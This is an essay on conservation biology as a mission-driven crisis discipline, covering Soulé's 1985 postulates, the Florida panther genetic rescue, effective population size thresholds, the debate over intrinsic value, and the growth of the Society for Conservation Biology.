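# Conservation biology as a mission-driven crisis discipline, and what it offers AI safety as a model

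## Conservation biology and the dispute over its mission

Conservation biology is the science of preventing the loss of species, their genetic variation and the ecosystems they form. American biologists organised it as a separate field in the 1980s, although wildlife managers in Australia and Europe had used the term for several decades, according to the science-teaching site Visionlearning. Unlike most sciences, it has a declared purpose. *What is Conservation Biology?*, by the biologist Michael Soulé (1985), described that purpose as providing "principles and tools for preserving biological diversity" and counted ethical norms as part of the field. Scientists inside and outside the field have argued ever since over whether a researcher can serve a cause and remain a reliable source of facts, and over whether the cause is well chosen.

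Much of the early research dealt with how fast small populations lose genetic variation, how likely they are to die out by chance, and how large a reserve they need. Conservation biologists have since begun to study farmland, private estates and cities, the corridors that let animals move between reserves, and the effects of a warming climate.

The Florida panther, the only breeding population of pumas east of the Mississippi, is one example of the work. By the early 1990s, hunting and urban growth had reduced it to fewer than 30 animals in and around the Everglades. Many showed signs of inbreeding, such as kinked tails, heart defects and undescended testicles. Population models projected extinction within 25 to 40 years unless pumas arrived from elsewhere. In 1995 biologists released eight females from Texas, at least five of which bred, and by 2023 the population was between 120 and 230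 adults and subadults.

Nobody could measure at the time of the release how likely it was that Texas DNA would entirely replace Florida DNA, along with any traits that suited the panthers to southern Florida. Three decades later, Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, checked for this by sequencing the genomes of 29 panthers from the years after the release. They found no stretch of the genome in which Texas ancestry had entirely displaced the original. Average heterozygosity, the share of DNA positions at which an animal's two copies differ, had more than doubled, from 0.00031 to 0.00073. Harmful mutations were still present, but a second, working copy now masked more of them. The rescue may not last. In the team's simulations, the gain in fitness faded within about 20 generations because the population stayed small. The biologists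 of 1995 had none of this evidence. They chose Texas pumas because they suspected that the two populations had once interbred, and because Texas pumas lacked the defects. Soulé used the term "crisis discipline" for a field that has to act like this, before all the facts are in.

Pumas live from British Columbia to the Strait of Magellan, so the release saved the panther as one distinctive population of a widespread animal. The case for the release rested on a judgement that such populations ought to persist, which could not be settled by genome sequencing. Reliance on such judgements makes conservation biology *mission-driven*, meaning that its members organise their work around a goal to achieve rather than a set of phenomena to explain. Soulé compared it with cancer biology, which also borrows from many disciplines and in which the border between pure and applied research is artificial.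 David Ehrenfeld, the first editor of the journal *Conservation Biology*, wrote in 1992 that the field was defined by its goal of halting or repairing the damage people were doing to species and ecosystems.

### Timber, fish and game

Governments employed scientists to look after nature long before the 1980s, mostly for what people could take from it. Curt Meine of the Aldo Leopold Foundation tells this history in the opening chapter of Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010). In the United States of the early 1900s, conservation chiefly meant using forests and other resources efficiently to provide, in the forester Gifford Pinchot's phrase, "the greatest good to the greatest number for the longest time". A rival camp wanted to protect wild places for their beauty and spiritual worth. It won parks and refuges, but the new federal agencies followed Pinchot. When demand for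 timber, fish and game rose after the Second World War, resource managers tried to raise the yield of each.

Soulé saw two main differences between these professions and the new field. First, although individual wildlife biologists might care about nature for its own sake, most of their budgets had to go to commercial and recreational uses. Second, foresters, fisheries biologists and wildlife managers concentrated on a few valuable trees, fishes, deer and waterfowl, a tiny fraction of the living things around them, while conservation biologists were concerned with the rest as well. In an old stand of firs, for example, a forester of the older school would ask how much timber could be cut without depleting it, while a conservation biologist would ask which owls, beetles and fungi depended on the stand and whether they would still be there in a few centuries.

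The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Aldo Leopold, who had worked for the US Forest Service and became the first professor of game management at the University of Wisconsin, told a joint meeting of ecologists and foresters in 1939 that nobody could rate a species as useful or harmful except for a given time and place. The encyclopedia entry *Wildlife Management* records that some American states were running programmes for animals that nobody hunted by the late 1960s and early 1970s. Soulé conceded that the distinction was beginning to disappear. Many foresters and wildlife managers thought conservation biologists were selling "old wine in a new bottle" and ignoring decades of practical experience. Their own history gave this complaint some support. Wildlife biologists had founded a professional body, The Wildlife Society, in 1937, and its executive director, Ken Williams, maintained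 in the society's *TWS celebrates 80 years of science and conservation* that its founders had meant science and conservation to support each other.

### What the field set out to save

Walter Rosen, a programme officer at the US National Research Council, coined the field's term for its subject, *biodiversity*, by shortening "biological diversity" while planning a public forum in Washington for September 1986. The word means the variety of life at every level, from the genes within a species to the species in a region and the ecosystems of the planet. A standard textbook, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016), defines it as "the sum total of all living things".

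Nobody can conserve the sum total of all living things. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar objected that on such a definition everything biological becomes a goal of conservation, which gives a planner with a limited budget no help. Biologists therefore work with stand-ins that they can count. The simplest is species richness, the number of species in a place, but this leaves out how common each species is. To capture that, ecologists can use the Shannon index,

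H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all individuals that belong to species i. With S species the index can be no higher than ln S, so the ratio J′ = H′ / ln S measures evenness on a scale from 0 to 1. Take two ponds, each with 1,000 fish of two species. Richness is the same in both. If the first pond has 500 of each species, its evenness is 1; if the second has 300 of one and 700 of the other, its evenness is about 0.88.

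Other measures weigh how much species differ in form, or how much separate evolutionary history they represent. Two planners who agree on every count of plants and animals can recommend different sites for a reserve, because one cares most about the number of species and the other about rare lineages. Measuring biodiversity therefore involves some choice about what matters, even before anyone lobbies a legislature. The word "biodiversity" has also had a public role from the beginning. David Takacs, who interviewed leading biologists about it, described it as a rallying cry that stands for many values as well as for the planet's species and processes.

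### Alarm and demand in the 1970s

Two developments of the 1970s turned scattered worries into a field. The first was the clearing of tropical rainforest, which is exceptionally rich in species. The people who raised the alarm, from about 1972, included field biologists, ecologists and taxonomists who worked in these forests. They were losing their research sites and the organisms they studied, and any species that lived only in a cleared patch would disappear with it. By the early 1980s, books and scientific reports had spread the worry well beyond specialists, and some of them traced the clearing to international development policies.

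The second development was legal. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, American federal agencies had to analyse the environmental effects of their decisions. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave scientists an unprecedented part in identifying threatened species and planning their recovery. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 was one of several further laws that widened the role of biologists, and international agreements on wetlands and on trade in wild species did the same abroad. Officials now needed answers to questions that nobody had needed to ask when the aim was a larger deer herd. Soulé listed some of the subjects on which agencies and private bodies were seeking advice by 1985:

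- where to put national parks and how large to make them
- how many animals make a viable population of a given species
- what chemical pollution and introduced species do to an ecosystem
- how, and how often, managers should intervene in existing refuges

He added that politics often forced such decisions to be made in haste. They also left some people worse off, since a larger park means forgone logging profits and may affect people who already live on the land. Biologists who had set out to study owls or ferns found their estimates being used in decisions that affected other people's livelihoods.

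### Advocacy and the edge of science

In the argument that followed, *advocacy* means developing, assessing or promoting policy positions, beyond doing research and publishing it. A geneticist who reports that Florida's panthers are inbred is doing research, but becomes an advocate by testifying that the state should stop building roads through panther habitat. Many cases fall in between. For example, a biologist who tells an agency that releasing Texas pumas is the best way to save the panther has recommended a policy, but for a goal the agency had already adopted.

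Scientists have practical as well as philosophical reasons to care where the line between science and non-science falls. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) introduced the term *boundary work* for scientists' efforts to draw that line, typically by contrasting science favourably with some other activity. He argued that boundary work helps scientists to win intellectual authority and careers, to deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and to protect research from political interference. Critics who dismissed early conservation biology as a passing fad, with too many models and too few data, were doing boundary work. Biologists also do it when they tell colleagues that advocates have stopped being scientists, or when they answer that speaking up is part of a scientist's job. Recognising the motive does not show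 who is right, because a line that benefits the people who draw it may still be in the right place.

Three positions have dominated the dispute. Supporters of separation hold that scientists should keep their policy preferences out of their research, report what is happening and what each option would lead to, and leave the choice to officials and voters. Supporters of open advocacy answer that the field already rests on the judgement that biodiversity is good, and that scientists who know a species is in trouble should say what ought to be done. Since about 2011, proponents of the *new conservation* have argued for changing the mission so that it serves people too. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), in *What is Conservation Science?*, call for strategies that jointly maximise the preservation of biodiversity and the improvement of human well-being.

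These positions do not all compete for the same ground. Separation and open advocacy concern how scientists should behave, while the new conservation concerns what conservation is for, and a biologist could combine it with either. Some of the disagreement is also beyond the reach of evidence. No survey or experiment will establish whether a species has value apart from its use to people. But each camp also relies on claims about what happens when a science has a mission, and four of these are open to checking:

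- *Credibility.* Do the public and policymakers trust scientists less once they have heard them recommend a policy?
- *Accuracy.* Have the field's warnings about extinction matched what later happened, and if they missed, in which direction?
- *Performance in court.* How has research by committed conservation biologists fared when opposing lawyers and rival experts had every reason to find its faults?
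- *Funding.* Do the foundations and conservation organisations that pay for much of the work influence which questions scientists ask, or which answers they report?

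## Soulé's 1985 statement of facts and values

Soulé published *What is Conservation Biology?* in the journal *BioScience* in December 1985. The eight-page paper describes the discipline he had in mind and lists its assumptions as four *functional postulates*, which are working propositions about how natural systems behave, and four *normative postulates*, which are statements of value such as "diversity of organisms is good". This mixture of science and values fits his education. In an April 2019 interview, published in *Revisiting Soule 1985* (Sridhar, 2021), Soulé named two main influences: Paul Ehrlich, the politically active population biologist who had supervised him in graduate school, and the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who had probably mattered more.

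### Acting before the facts are in

Soulé wrote that in a crisis discipline, "one must act before knowing all the facts". Its members often have to make recommendations before they are comfortable with the theory or data behind them. They rely on intuition as well as information, and he called such fields a mixture of science and art.

Soulé wrote that conservation biology is to ecology as surgery is to physiology and war is to political science. A surgeon with a bleeding patient must act on what physiologists have learned so far. The surgeon also has a goal, the patient's recovery, that does not come from physiology. The comparison with war is less comfortable, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to fight. Soulé drew a fuller parallel with cancer biology. When Sridhar asked why he had chosen it, Soulé guessed that it was because both names start with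 C, but he could not remember exactly.

His main example came from Western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were so fast, and so hard to reverse, that the Indonesian government set up a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas proposed, but they seemed likely to hold species that lived nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed it. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and within four years development had ruled out all but minor adjustments. If the government had waited for full surveys, it would probably have found less land to protect. The case is good evidence of the harm delay can do, but weaker evidence that such guesses are usually right, since Soulé could choose one that had turned out well.

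### How natural systems behave

Soulé wrote that the functional postulates rested partly on evidence, partly on theory and partly on intuition. He began with coevolution, the idea that many of the species in a natural community have evolved in response to one another. Prey animals have adapted to particular predators, and plant-eating insects to particular plants. Perhaps most animal species depend on a single host, so the extinction of one plant species can also wipe out dozens or even hundreds of small species. He did not think every species was essential to its community, but he argued that nobody can be sure in advance which ones are, and he cited Aldo Leopold's advice to save all the parts. He rejected the rival theory that communities assemble at random, but conceded that harsh conditions and accidents of dispersal sometimes matter more than relations between species.

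Soulé next argued that many ecological processes fail when the area is too small. A single fire can burn every patch of old forest in a small reserve, but some patches will usually escape in a large one. Small reserves may also lack the predators and spare habitat that stop one species from multiplying until it strips the others' food supply. Soulé concluded that species last longer in larger reserves. He acknowledged a consensus that several small sites can hold as many species as one large site if animals and plants can move between them, but added that species generally die out faster in the small ones.

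Soulé also postulates that nature reserves can never be in balance for large, rare animals. These animals will sometimes die out in a reserve, others are unlikely to wander in from outside, and the reserve is too small for new species to evolve. Managers therefore have to move animals between reserves, as they did with the Texas pumas. The drawback is that regular transfers keep the separate populations from evolving in different directions.

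### How small is too small

The postulate with the most practical influence concerns small populations, in which chance begins to outweigh natural selection. According to Soulé, the risk of dying out through bad luck in births and deaths climbs steeply below about 10 to 30 individuals. For example, the chance that all animals in a generation are the same sex is 1 in 16 for a generation of five, but about 1 in 500,000 for a generation of 20. Florida's panthers, with fewer than 30 left in the early 1990s, were in or near the range Soulé gave.

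His genetic thresholds use a different count. *Effective population size*, written Nₑ, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of animals, because some parents leave many offspring and others none. Where the only complication is an unequal number of breeding males (Nm) and females (Nf),

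Nₑ = 4NmNf / (Nm + Nf).

A herd of 95 mares and 5 stallions has an effective population size of 19. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early calculation for a breed of nearly 700 horses. The breed's effective size was about two dozen because breeders favoured a few popular stallions.

Soulé expected inbreeding to cause a chronic loss of fitness in populations with an effective size below 50 to 100. He expected those below a few hundred to steadily lose genetic variation, and with it some of their capacity to adapt. He and the geneticist Ian Franklin had proposed similar figures in 1980, and biologists turned these into the "50/500 rule", which calls for an effective size of 50 to avoid inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to evolve indefinitely.

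Neither number had much data behind it. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, traced the 50 to the opinion of animal breeders and limited records of domestic and laboratory animals, which live easier lives than wild ones. They recalculated it as follows. A population loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its heterozygosity in each generation, so after t generations its inbreeding coefficient is

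F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ.

With an effective size of 50, F reaches about 0.05 after five generations. Given the load of hidden harmful mutations that an earlier review had estimated for wild populations, average fitness then falls to about e^(−6F), or 74 per cent, of its original value. In their view, a 26 per cent loss in five generations was intolerable. In experiments, housefly populations with an effective size of about 90 also suffered from inbreeding within five generations.

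The figure of 500 is the effective population size (Nₑ) at which mutation adds useful genetic variation as fast as chance removes it. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of that variation each generation, so if mutation replaces about a thousandth, the two balance at 500. Frankham and colleagues objected that the calculation suited traits with little bearing on survival, and that the traits that matter most for fitness need an effective size of at least 1,000. They recommended doubling the thresholds of 50 and 500 to 100 and 1,000.

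Other geneticists disagreed. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012) had already defended the original rule, and when its defenders restated their case, Frankham (2014) replied that even doubling it was conservative. Governments kept the older figure in 2022, when the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted an indicator that measures the share of populations with an effective size above 500. *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* (Hoban, Forester and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different complaint, that effective size predicts heterozygosity well but not how many versions of each gene survive.

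In many cases the choice between the two rules makes no difference. According to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* (2025), the otters of Wales and England fall short of both 500 and 1,000. Across species, effective size averages 10 to 20 per cent of the number of animals. If that ratio holds for Florida's panthers, the 120 to 230 adults and subadults alive in 2023 had an effective size below 50, too small even by the more lenient standard. The choice does matter for classification. Doubling the thresholds would raise the population limit for a "critically endangered" species on the international Red List from 250 to 500, and many more species would qualify.

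Frankham and colleagues defended such rules in Soulé's terms. A conservation body that hears of a parcel of land for sale has to decide quickly whether to buy it, usually without a study of the species living there. If it has no rule of thumb, politicians and officials will generally decide without any science.

### Four statements of value

The first normative postulate is that diversity of organisms is good. Soulé wrote that this "cannot be tested or proven". He speculated that people may have an inborn liking for variety, and pointed to the 100 million annual visits to American zoos and 200 million to national parks.

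He derived a corollary from this postulate, that the untimely extinction of populations and species is bad. "Untimely" excludes natural extinction, which Soulé regarded as neutral or even good, since better-adapted organisms replace those that disappear and new species offset the losses. He added that few, if any, of the hundreds of vertebrate extinctions of recent centuries had been natural. He considered a population more valuable if it was genetically distinctive, played an important ecological role, or was one of the few remaining populations of its species.

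Soulé refused to extend this concern to the suffering of individual animals. He argued that evolution could not proceed without hunger, disease and predation, so a biologist who rescues an abandoned fledgling does nothing for its species unless so few birds remain that its genes might matter. He called conservation and animal welfare conceptually distinct and wanted them to stay politically separate. This had practical consequences, because the measures he said reserves would need included culling and eradicating feral animals. He felt more strongly about the distinction in 2019, when he told Sridhar that he shared people's distress at animal suffering but considered the survival of biodiversity more important.

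Soulé's next value, that ecological complexity is good, expresses a preference for wilderness over gardens. Cities such as Sydney, Athens and San Diego may contain more kinds of tree than the habitat they replaced. But gardeners plant much the same roses, citrus and bougainvilleas in all of them, which makes the world as a whole more uniform. Soulé admitted that ecologists could not prove that their preference should guide land management. Even if a loss of species turned land to desert, calling that bad would require a further value judgement.

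He then proposed that evolution is good, with the possible corollary that people ought to let it continue in as many undisturbed habitats as they can. He wrote that "Evolution is the machine, and life is its product", and suggested that anyone who thinks life is good can hardly be neutral about the process that made it. This does not follow, because a person can value the product of a process without valuing the process, and much of natural selection consists of the suffering he had just set aside.

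The last postulate, which Soulé called the most fundamental, is that biotic diversity has *intrinsic value*, meaning value apart from any use to people. He described the value of species as "neither conferred nor revocable" and wrote that it comes from their long evolutionary history and potential, or even from their mere existence. Soulé believed that most conservationists and many biologists shared his values. In a footnote, he acknowledged that loggers, hunters and developers often love nature just as much, and that some of them honestly disagree about what is ethical.

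### What follows from the facts alone

Nobody can derive a recommendation from the functional postulates without adding a goal. The same population threshold that marks danger for panthers is useful to a team trying to rid an island of rats, because chance may help eliminate the last few. The functional postulates support conditional advice, such as "to keep this population from losing fitness, keep its effective size above 100". This is often all an agency wants. If a legislature has already decided to save a species, a biologist can work out how large its reserve should be without holding any of Soulé's values.

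However, the numbers in such advice depend partly on a value judgment about how much harm to accept. Frankham and colleagues treated a fitness loss of 10 per cent as tolerable by analogy with zoo breeding, where a common aim is to keep 90 per cent of genetic variation for a century. Under their formula, limiting the loss to 10 per cent requires an effective population size of 142. They settled on "at least 100" because the data were limited and natural selection might remove some of the harmful mutations. Someone willing to accept a 30 per cent loss would need an effective size of only about 41 and could keep using the old rule of 50.

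Philosophers have found a similar choice in ordinary statistics, called *inductive risk*. Suppose biologists are testing whether a road harms panthers. By convention, they report an effect only if a harmless road would produce data this striking less than 5 per cent of the time. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but, with the same amount of data, misses more real harms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, deciding which mistake to guard against requires a view about which would be worse, and some writers have argued that environmental scientists should worry more about missed harms.

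Soulé's values also lead to different recommendations. He expected that nearly 2,000 species of large mammals and birds would need captive breeding to survive, and that zoos might eventually store many of them as frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. If only the diversity of organisms mattered, preserving species this way would be enough. Insisting on wild populations and large parks makes sense only if one also values complex ecosystems or continuing evolution. The step from 50 to 500 likewise depends on valuing continuing evolution, because the larger number protects the capacity to evolve over a period far longer than any management plan.

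### The argument over intrinsic value

All these recommendations need some goal, but they may not need intrinsic value. The philosopher Bryan Norton argued that they do not. Under his *convergence hypothesis*, people who care only about human interests, if they take a broad and long enough view of them, will support the same policies as people who value nature for itself. Future generations will need clean water, fertile soil and new medicines, and will want beauty, wonder and the chance to learn from other species. If Norton is right, claims about intrinsic value add nothing to the case for conservation and divide its supporters.

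The hardest cases for Norton are rare and obscure species. The Devil's Hole pupfish is a thumb-sized fish confined to a desert pool, where farmers' wells were lowering the water. Edwin Pister, a California state fishery biologist, fought for it all the way to the US Supreme Court and won. Colleagues kept asking him what good it was. For years he tried to find a use for the fish, such as clues to kidney disease from its tolerance of salty water, before settling on the reply "What good are you?" In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, J. Baird Callicott uses the story to argue that everyone already believes in at least their own intrinsic value. Callicott adds that the biosphere would work just as well without the pupfish. David Ehrenfeld had argued more generally that the species closest to extinction are usually the scarcest and most local, and so the least likely to matter to an ecosystem.

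Later research has made it harder in some respects to defend biodiversity on the grounds that it is useful. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, notes that many species play much the same role as others, and that an ecosystem that loses important species may change into a different kind of ecosystem rather than collapse, as when prairie turns to forest. Research on how far ecosystems depend on diversity continues, and Morrow thinks it risky to make the whole value of biodiversity depend on the results.

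Callicott had two further replies to Norton. The first was that people should give the right reasons for doing right. Lincoln could have told planters that hired labour was cheaper than slavery, but cost was not what made slavery wrong. The second, which Callicott took from the philosopher Warwick Fox, concerned the burden of proof. Environmentalists had to go to court to stop a timber company from felling an old forest. If the law recognised the forest's intrinsic value, the company would have to justify felling it. This would be a large change, but governments could make it without appealing to intrinsic value. To protect people, they already make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and they could treat forests the same way.

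Sahotra Sarkar looked for a position between the two in *Biodiversity and Environmental Philosophy* (2005). He doubted that intrinsic value could support an ethic of conservation and proposed *transformative value* instead, meaning biodiversity's ability to change what people value. For example, a visitor who cares nothing for rainforests may come home from one wanting to protect them. But insects and snakes may turn another visitor against the forest, and many things besides forests change people's preferences. Sarkar answered that biodiversity does so systematically, because scientists study it and science changes what people want. This may persuade a biologist, but a critic could reply that consumer markets change people's wants at least as thoroughly.

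Defenders of intrinsic value also have a problem, because their clearest arguments apply to individual animals rather than species. In *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom*, Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson ask which human trait gives people intrinsic value and then look for it elsewhere in nature. If the trait is the capacity to feel pain, mammals and birds qualify. But a species can't feel pain, and the argument gives a feral goat as strong a claim as a rare one, a conclusion Soulé wanted to keep out of conservation. To include species and ecosystems, Vucetich and colleagues use Leopold's idea that people owe respect to fellow members of a community, a looser argument that fewer philosophers accept. Opinion polls also fail to show that people value diversity. In surveys the researchers described in The Conversation, more than 80 per cent of Ohio residents, and of American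 adults overall, agreed that wildlife has intrinsic value, but someone could agree out of concern for individual deer without having any view about diversity.

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "intrinsic value". Morrow separates a weak sense, in which a thing has intrinsic value if people have reason to value it for more than its uses, from stronger senses, in which it has moral standing or a value that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Biodiversity is a property of living things, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe duties to a property. But people can value a property for its own sake, as they do beauty. The weak sense is enough for Soulé's purposes, since it lets a planner count the extinction of the pupfish as a loss even if no human is worse off. Morrow accepts that it does not establish how much money to spend on preventing that loss.

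Soulé's wording in 1985 belonged with the stronger senses, since a value that nobody conferred cannot depend on human opinion. By 2019 he had changed his mind. He told Sridhar that the value of biotic diversity was intrinsic "to our way of thinking, not to nature so much", and that it was all a matter of human psychology. "I don't think there is such a thing as intrinsic anymore", he said. This is close to the view of Callicott, who treats "value" as first a verb, so nature has intrinsic value when somebody values it for its own sake. Soulé thought he would keep the other three values, and little in his practical programme depended on the one he gave up. He would also have expanded the functional postulates to cover changes in technology, culture and politics. He said climate change had been missing in 1985 because "we didn't know about climate change". By then the Society for Conservation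 Biology, which he had helped to found, was more committed to intrinsic value than he was. The first of the five "organizational values" it published in 2011 was that natural diversity has intrinsic value.

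## Building a society, a journal and degree programmes

When Soulé's paper appeared in December 1985, the discipline it described already had a name, a founding book and a professional society, formed that May. The discipline began as an attempt to bring genetics into conservation. In 1974, while on sabbatical in Australia, Soulé visited the geneticist Otto Frankel, who suggested they write a book on the subject together. Soulé's work on the book led to the First International Conference on Conservation Biology in September 1978. He told Sridhar that he thought of the name "conservation biology" in the shower, as a variation on Paul Ehrlich's "population biology". Others had already used the name, but not for an organised field.

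Outsiders saw the 1978 meeting as "an odd assortment of academics, zoo-keepers, and wildlife conservationists", according to Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich. In 1980 Soulé and Bruce Wilcox published the proceedings as *Conservation Biology: An Evolutionary-Ecological Perspective*. They called conservation biology a new field, "or at least a new rallying point" for biologists who wanted to pool their knowledge and techniques. "Rallying point" was easier to defend, since the participants had brought most of their methods from population genetics, ecology and zoo management.

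### From Ann Arbor to Bozeman

The second conference met at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in May 1985. Two committees, under Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, considered whether the field needed a society and a journal. According to Soulé's account, reproduced in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*, the meeting heard from both chairmen and then, at about 5 p.m. on 8 May, approved by acclamation an informal motion to organise a society. "I was asked to take it from there", he wrote. He became the first president of the Society for Conservation Biology (SCB), which filed its articles of incorporation in California in April 1986.

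The society soon chose David Ehrenfeld to edit its journal. Ehrenfeld had a background in medicine and physiological ecology and had written an early textbook, *Biological Conservation* (1970), in which he warned that conservation was unlikely to work without a firm scientific basis. The first issue of *Conservation Biology* came out in May 1987 with 25 papers. All of them came from the Ann Arbor conference, so the issue shows what the founders were working on but not how many other scientists wanted to publish there. In June more than 200 people attended the first annual meeting, at Montana State University in Bozeman, which included symposia on disease, genetics, habitat edges and student training.

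The National Academy of Sciences and the Smithsonian Institution held the National Forum on BioDiversity in Washington on 21–24 September 1986 and broadcast it by satellite to audiences in the United States and abroad. They planned it independently of SCB. The new society did not have to persuade the scientific establishment that the loss of species deserved attention, because part of that establishment was already saying so. The proceedings, published in 1988 as *Biodiversity*, brought the message to more people.

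Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. Meine's chapter is adapted from *A Mission-Driven Discipline*, an article that Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) wrote for the society's own journal. The dates are easy to check, but it is an insiders' view that the field spread because it responded to both new knowledge and new demands on biologists. Meine acknowledged that the field was too young for anyone to see it with detachment.

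### Teaching across departments

Most conservation problems require knowledge from more than one university department. A student working on the Florida panther needs genetics to judge the effects of inbreeding, and some law and economics to understand what an agency can do on private land. Programmes that combined such subjects were only beginning to appear in 1990, when Susan Jacobson described the obstacles they faced. She identified problems with the structure of universities, communication between departments, the reward system, research, the curriculum and evaluation.

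Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, similarly complained that American universities had "high disciplinary walls" and rewarded people who brought in large sums for low-risk work. Under such a system, a young biologist who spent two years on a project with sociologists might have little to show a promotion committee of biologists. Meffe thought much of the field's activity was taking place elsewhere, in government agencies, advocacy groups and even companies that extract natural resources.

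Conservation biology programmes multiplied. In 1995 the journal *Conservation Biology* published a directory of graduate programmes by Jacobson and several colleagues, which the Society for Conservation Biology later put online, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In 1997 Meffe pointed to many courses and degrees, several textbooks, and agency courses that taught the subject to staff. The founders had come from other specialities, but universities were now producing the first students trained as conservation biologists. Meffe had co-written one of the textbooks and later edited the society's journal. He presented his assessment as personal opinion and left a critical evaluation to others.

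Such an evaluation was slow to come. Slater, Keane and colleagues studied conservation teaching in Britain and Australia. They found repeated calls for graduates who could work across disciplines, but hardly anyone had documented what conservation courses taught.

### Old wine in a new bottle

Wildlife managers had a particular reason to resent the new field. Its founders, mostly university geneticists and ecologists, proposed to tell them how to look after animals they had been managing for decades. Meine traces the charge that the field was "old wine in a new bottle" to articles by Teer in 1988 and by Jensen and Krausman in 1993.

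The charge was partly fair in the case of habitat edges, one of the subjects at Bozeman. Aldo Leopold's *Game Management* had explained in 1933 that many game animals do best where two habitats meet, and managers cleared openings in forests to create more such places. Conservation biologists studied edges mainly as a cause of loss, because species that need the interior of a forest decline when clearings break it up. The wildlife managers were right that they already knew about edges, but they used that knowledge for a different aim and could see an improvement in a clearing that conservation biologists considered damage.

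Critics in other fields had different complaints, many of which *Science* collected in 1992. They called conservation biology a fad with too many models and too few data, and thought it depended on fashionable environmental ideas and whatever money was available. They also found it shapeless, too theoretical and too short of techniques to be useful in practice. Some accused its North American members of indifference to other countries' conservation traditions. A critic could consistently call the field both old and too theoretical if the theory was its only new part and the useful work was older.

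Ehrenfeld replied that year by defining the field by its goal. He added that specialists in many subjects found it difficult, even hypocritical, to carry on as usual with "blinders firmly in place, in a world that is falling apart". Defining the field this way is a good answer to the charge of shapelessness, since people who share a goal can borrow methods from anywhere, but it does not address the shortage of data. The threshold of 50 was still poorly supported, and the urgency of the problem did not make it more accurate. Ehrenfeld could fairly say, though, that managers would be making decisions whether or not they had better numbers.

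By 1997 Meffe saw the influence of conservation biology in recent issues of *Fisheries* and *The Wildlife Society Bulletin*, two journals of the older professions. He suggested that those professions' attachment to tradition had helped to create the field, because people unhappy with it had looked for an alternative. But he conceded part of the critics' case, writing that conservation biology was "still too academic" and needed to be more practical.

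Sceptics had expected conservation biology to fade, but it grew big enough to be accused of crowding out neighbouring fields. In *Is Conservation Ecology Destroying Ecology?*, an undated essay, the ecologist Charles Krebs wrote that conservation biology had become a dominant influence on ecology within 20 years. He thought scientific bandwagons were mostly good, because they attracted students and public support, but harmful when they promoted fads and drew too much money away from basic research.

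### Members, papers and jobs

The Society for Conservation Biology grew fast for two decades. In July 2005 it had more than 9,000 members in 120 countries. According to its *Annual Report 2006*, membership passed 12,000 the next year, in more than 140 countries, and grew fastest among students and residents of developing countries. The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation organisation, subsidised part of this growth by sponsoring hundreds of the members from poorer countries. Attendance at the annual meeting is a stricter measure of growth, because most people have to travel to it. It rose from a little over 200 people in Bozeman to 1,686 people from 88 countries in Port Elizabeth, South Africa, in 2007.

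*Clout of Africa* (2007), an issue of the Society for Conservation Biology's newsletter, reports that submissions to the society's journal rose from 302 manuscripts in 1993–94 to 805 in 2006. The editor rejected half of the 2006 submissions without sending them to reviewers, and the journal accepted about one in six overall. The same issue reports that the journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a recent paper receives in a year, reached a record 4.11 before slipping to 3.76 for 2006. The library record for *Can a Conservation‐Oriented Scientific Society Remain Relevant in the 21st Century?* (Carroll, 2014) gives the journal an h-index of 222, meaning that 222 of its papers have at least 222 citations each.

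These numbers show that the field was not a fad. They are weaker evidence that other scientists had come to respect it, because many of the citations may have come from conservation biologists themselves. The complaint about American dominance was still partly justified, because scientists based in the United States were first authors of almost half the papers submitted and accepted in 2006.

Students also needed employers. Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *A view of the global conservation job market and how to succeed in it*, argued that government commitments had made the need for trained conservation scientists and managers greater than ever, but that training had lagged behind. Blickley, Deiner and Garbach (2013) argued that conservation scientists need a diverse set of skills, and that new graduates are more likely to get a job if their CV or interview shows that they already have the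 skills the job requires. Both articles cite Jacobson's 1990 work, so researchers were still discussing the difficulty of training students for conservation work a quarter of a century later.

### An office for policy

SCB was slower to enter politics than its mission might suggest. For more than a decade, its governors discussed hiring an executive director or opening a policy office in Washington. In June 2000 they agreed to set up an executive office, which opened in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2001. SCB got the money for a policy office only in 2006, after what the annual report called 20 years of "anxious preparation and debate".

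John Fitzgerald became the first policy director in January 2007. The stated purpose was "to inform policy with conservation science", and the society chose five subjects to start with:

- climate change
- scientific integrity in government decisions
- treaties and other international agreements affecting biodiversity
- biological security
- investment and procurement

That summer the governors also adopted a guideline for policy positions. The policy committee would ask five experts to review a proposed position before deciding on it, although its chair could go ahead without them in urgent cases. The exception suits a crisis discipline, but it allows positions to skip review when haste makes mistakes most likely.

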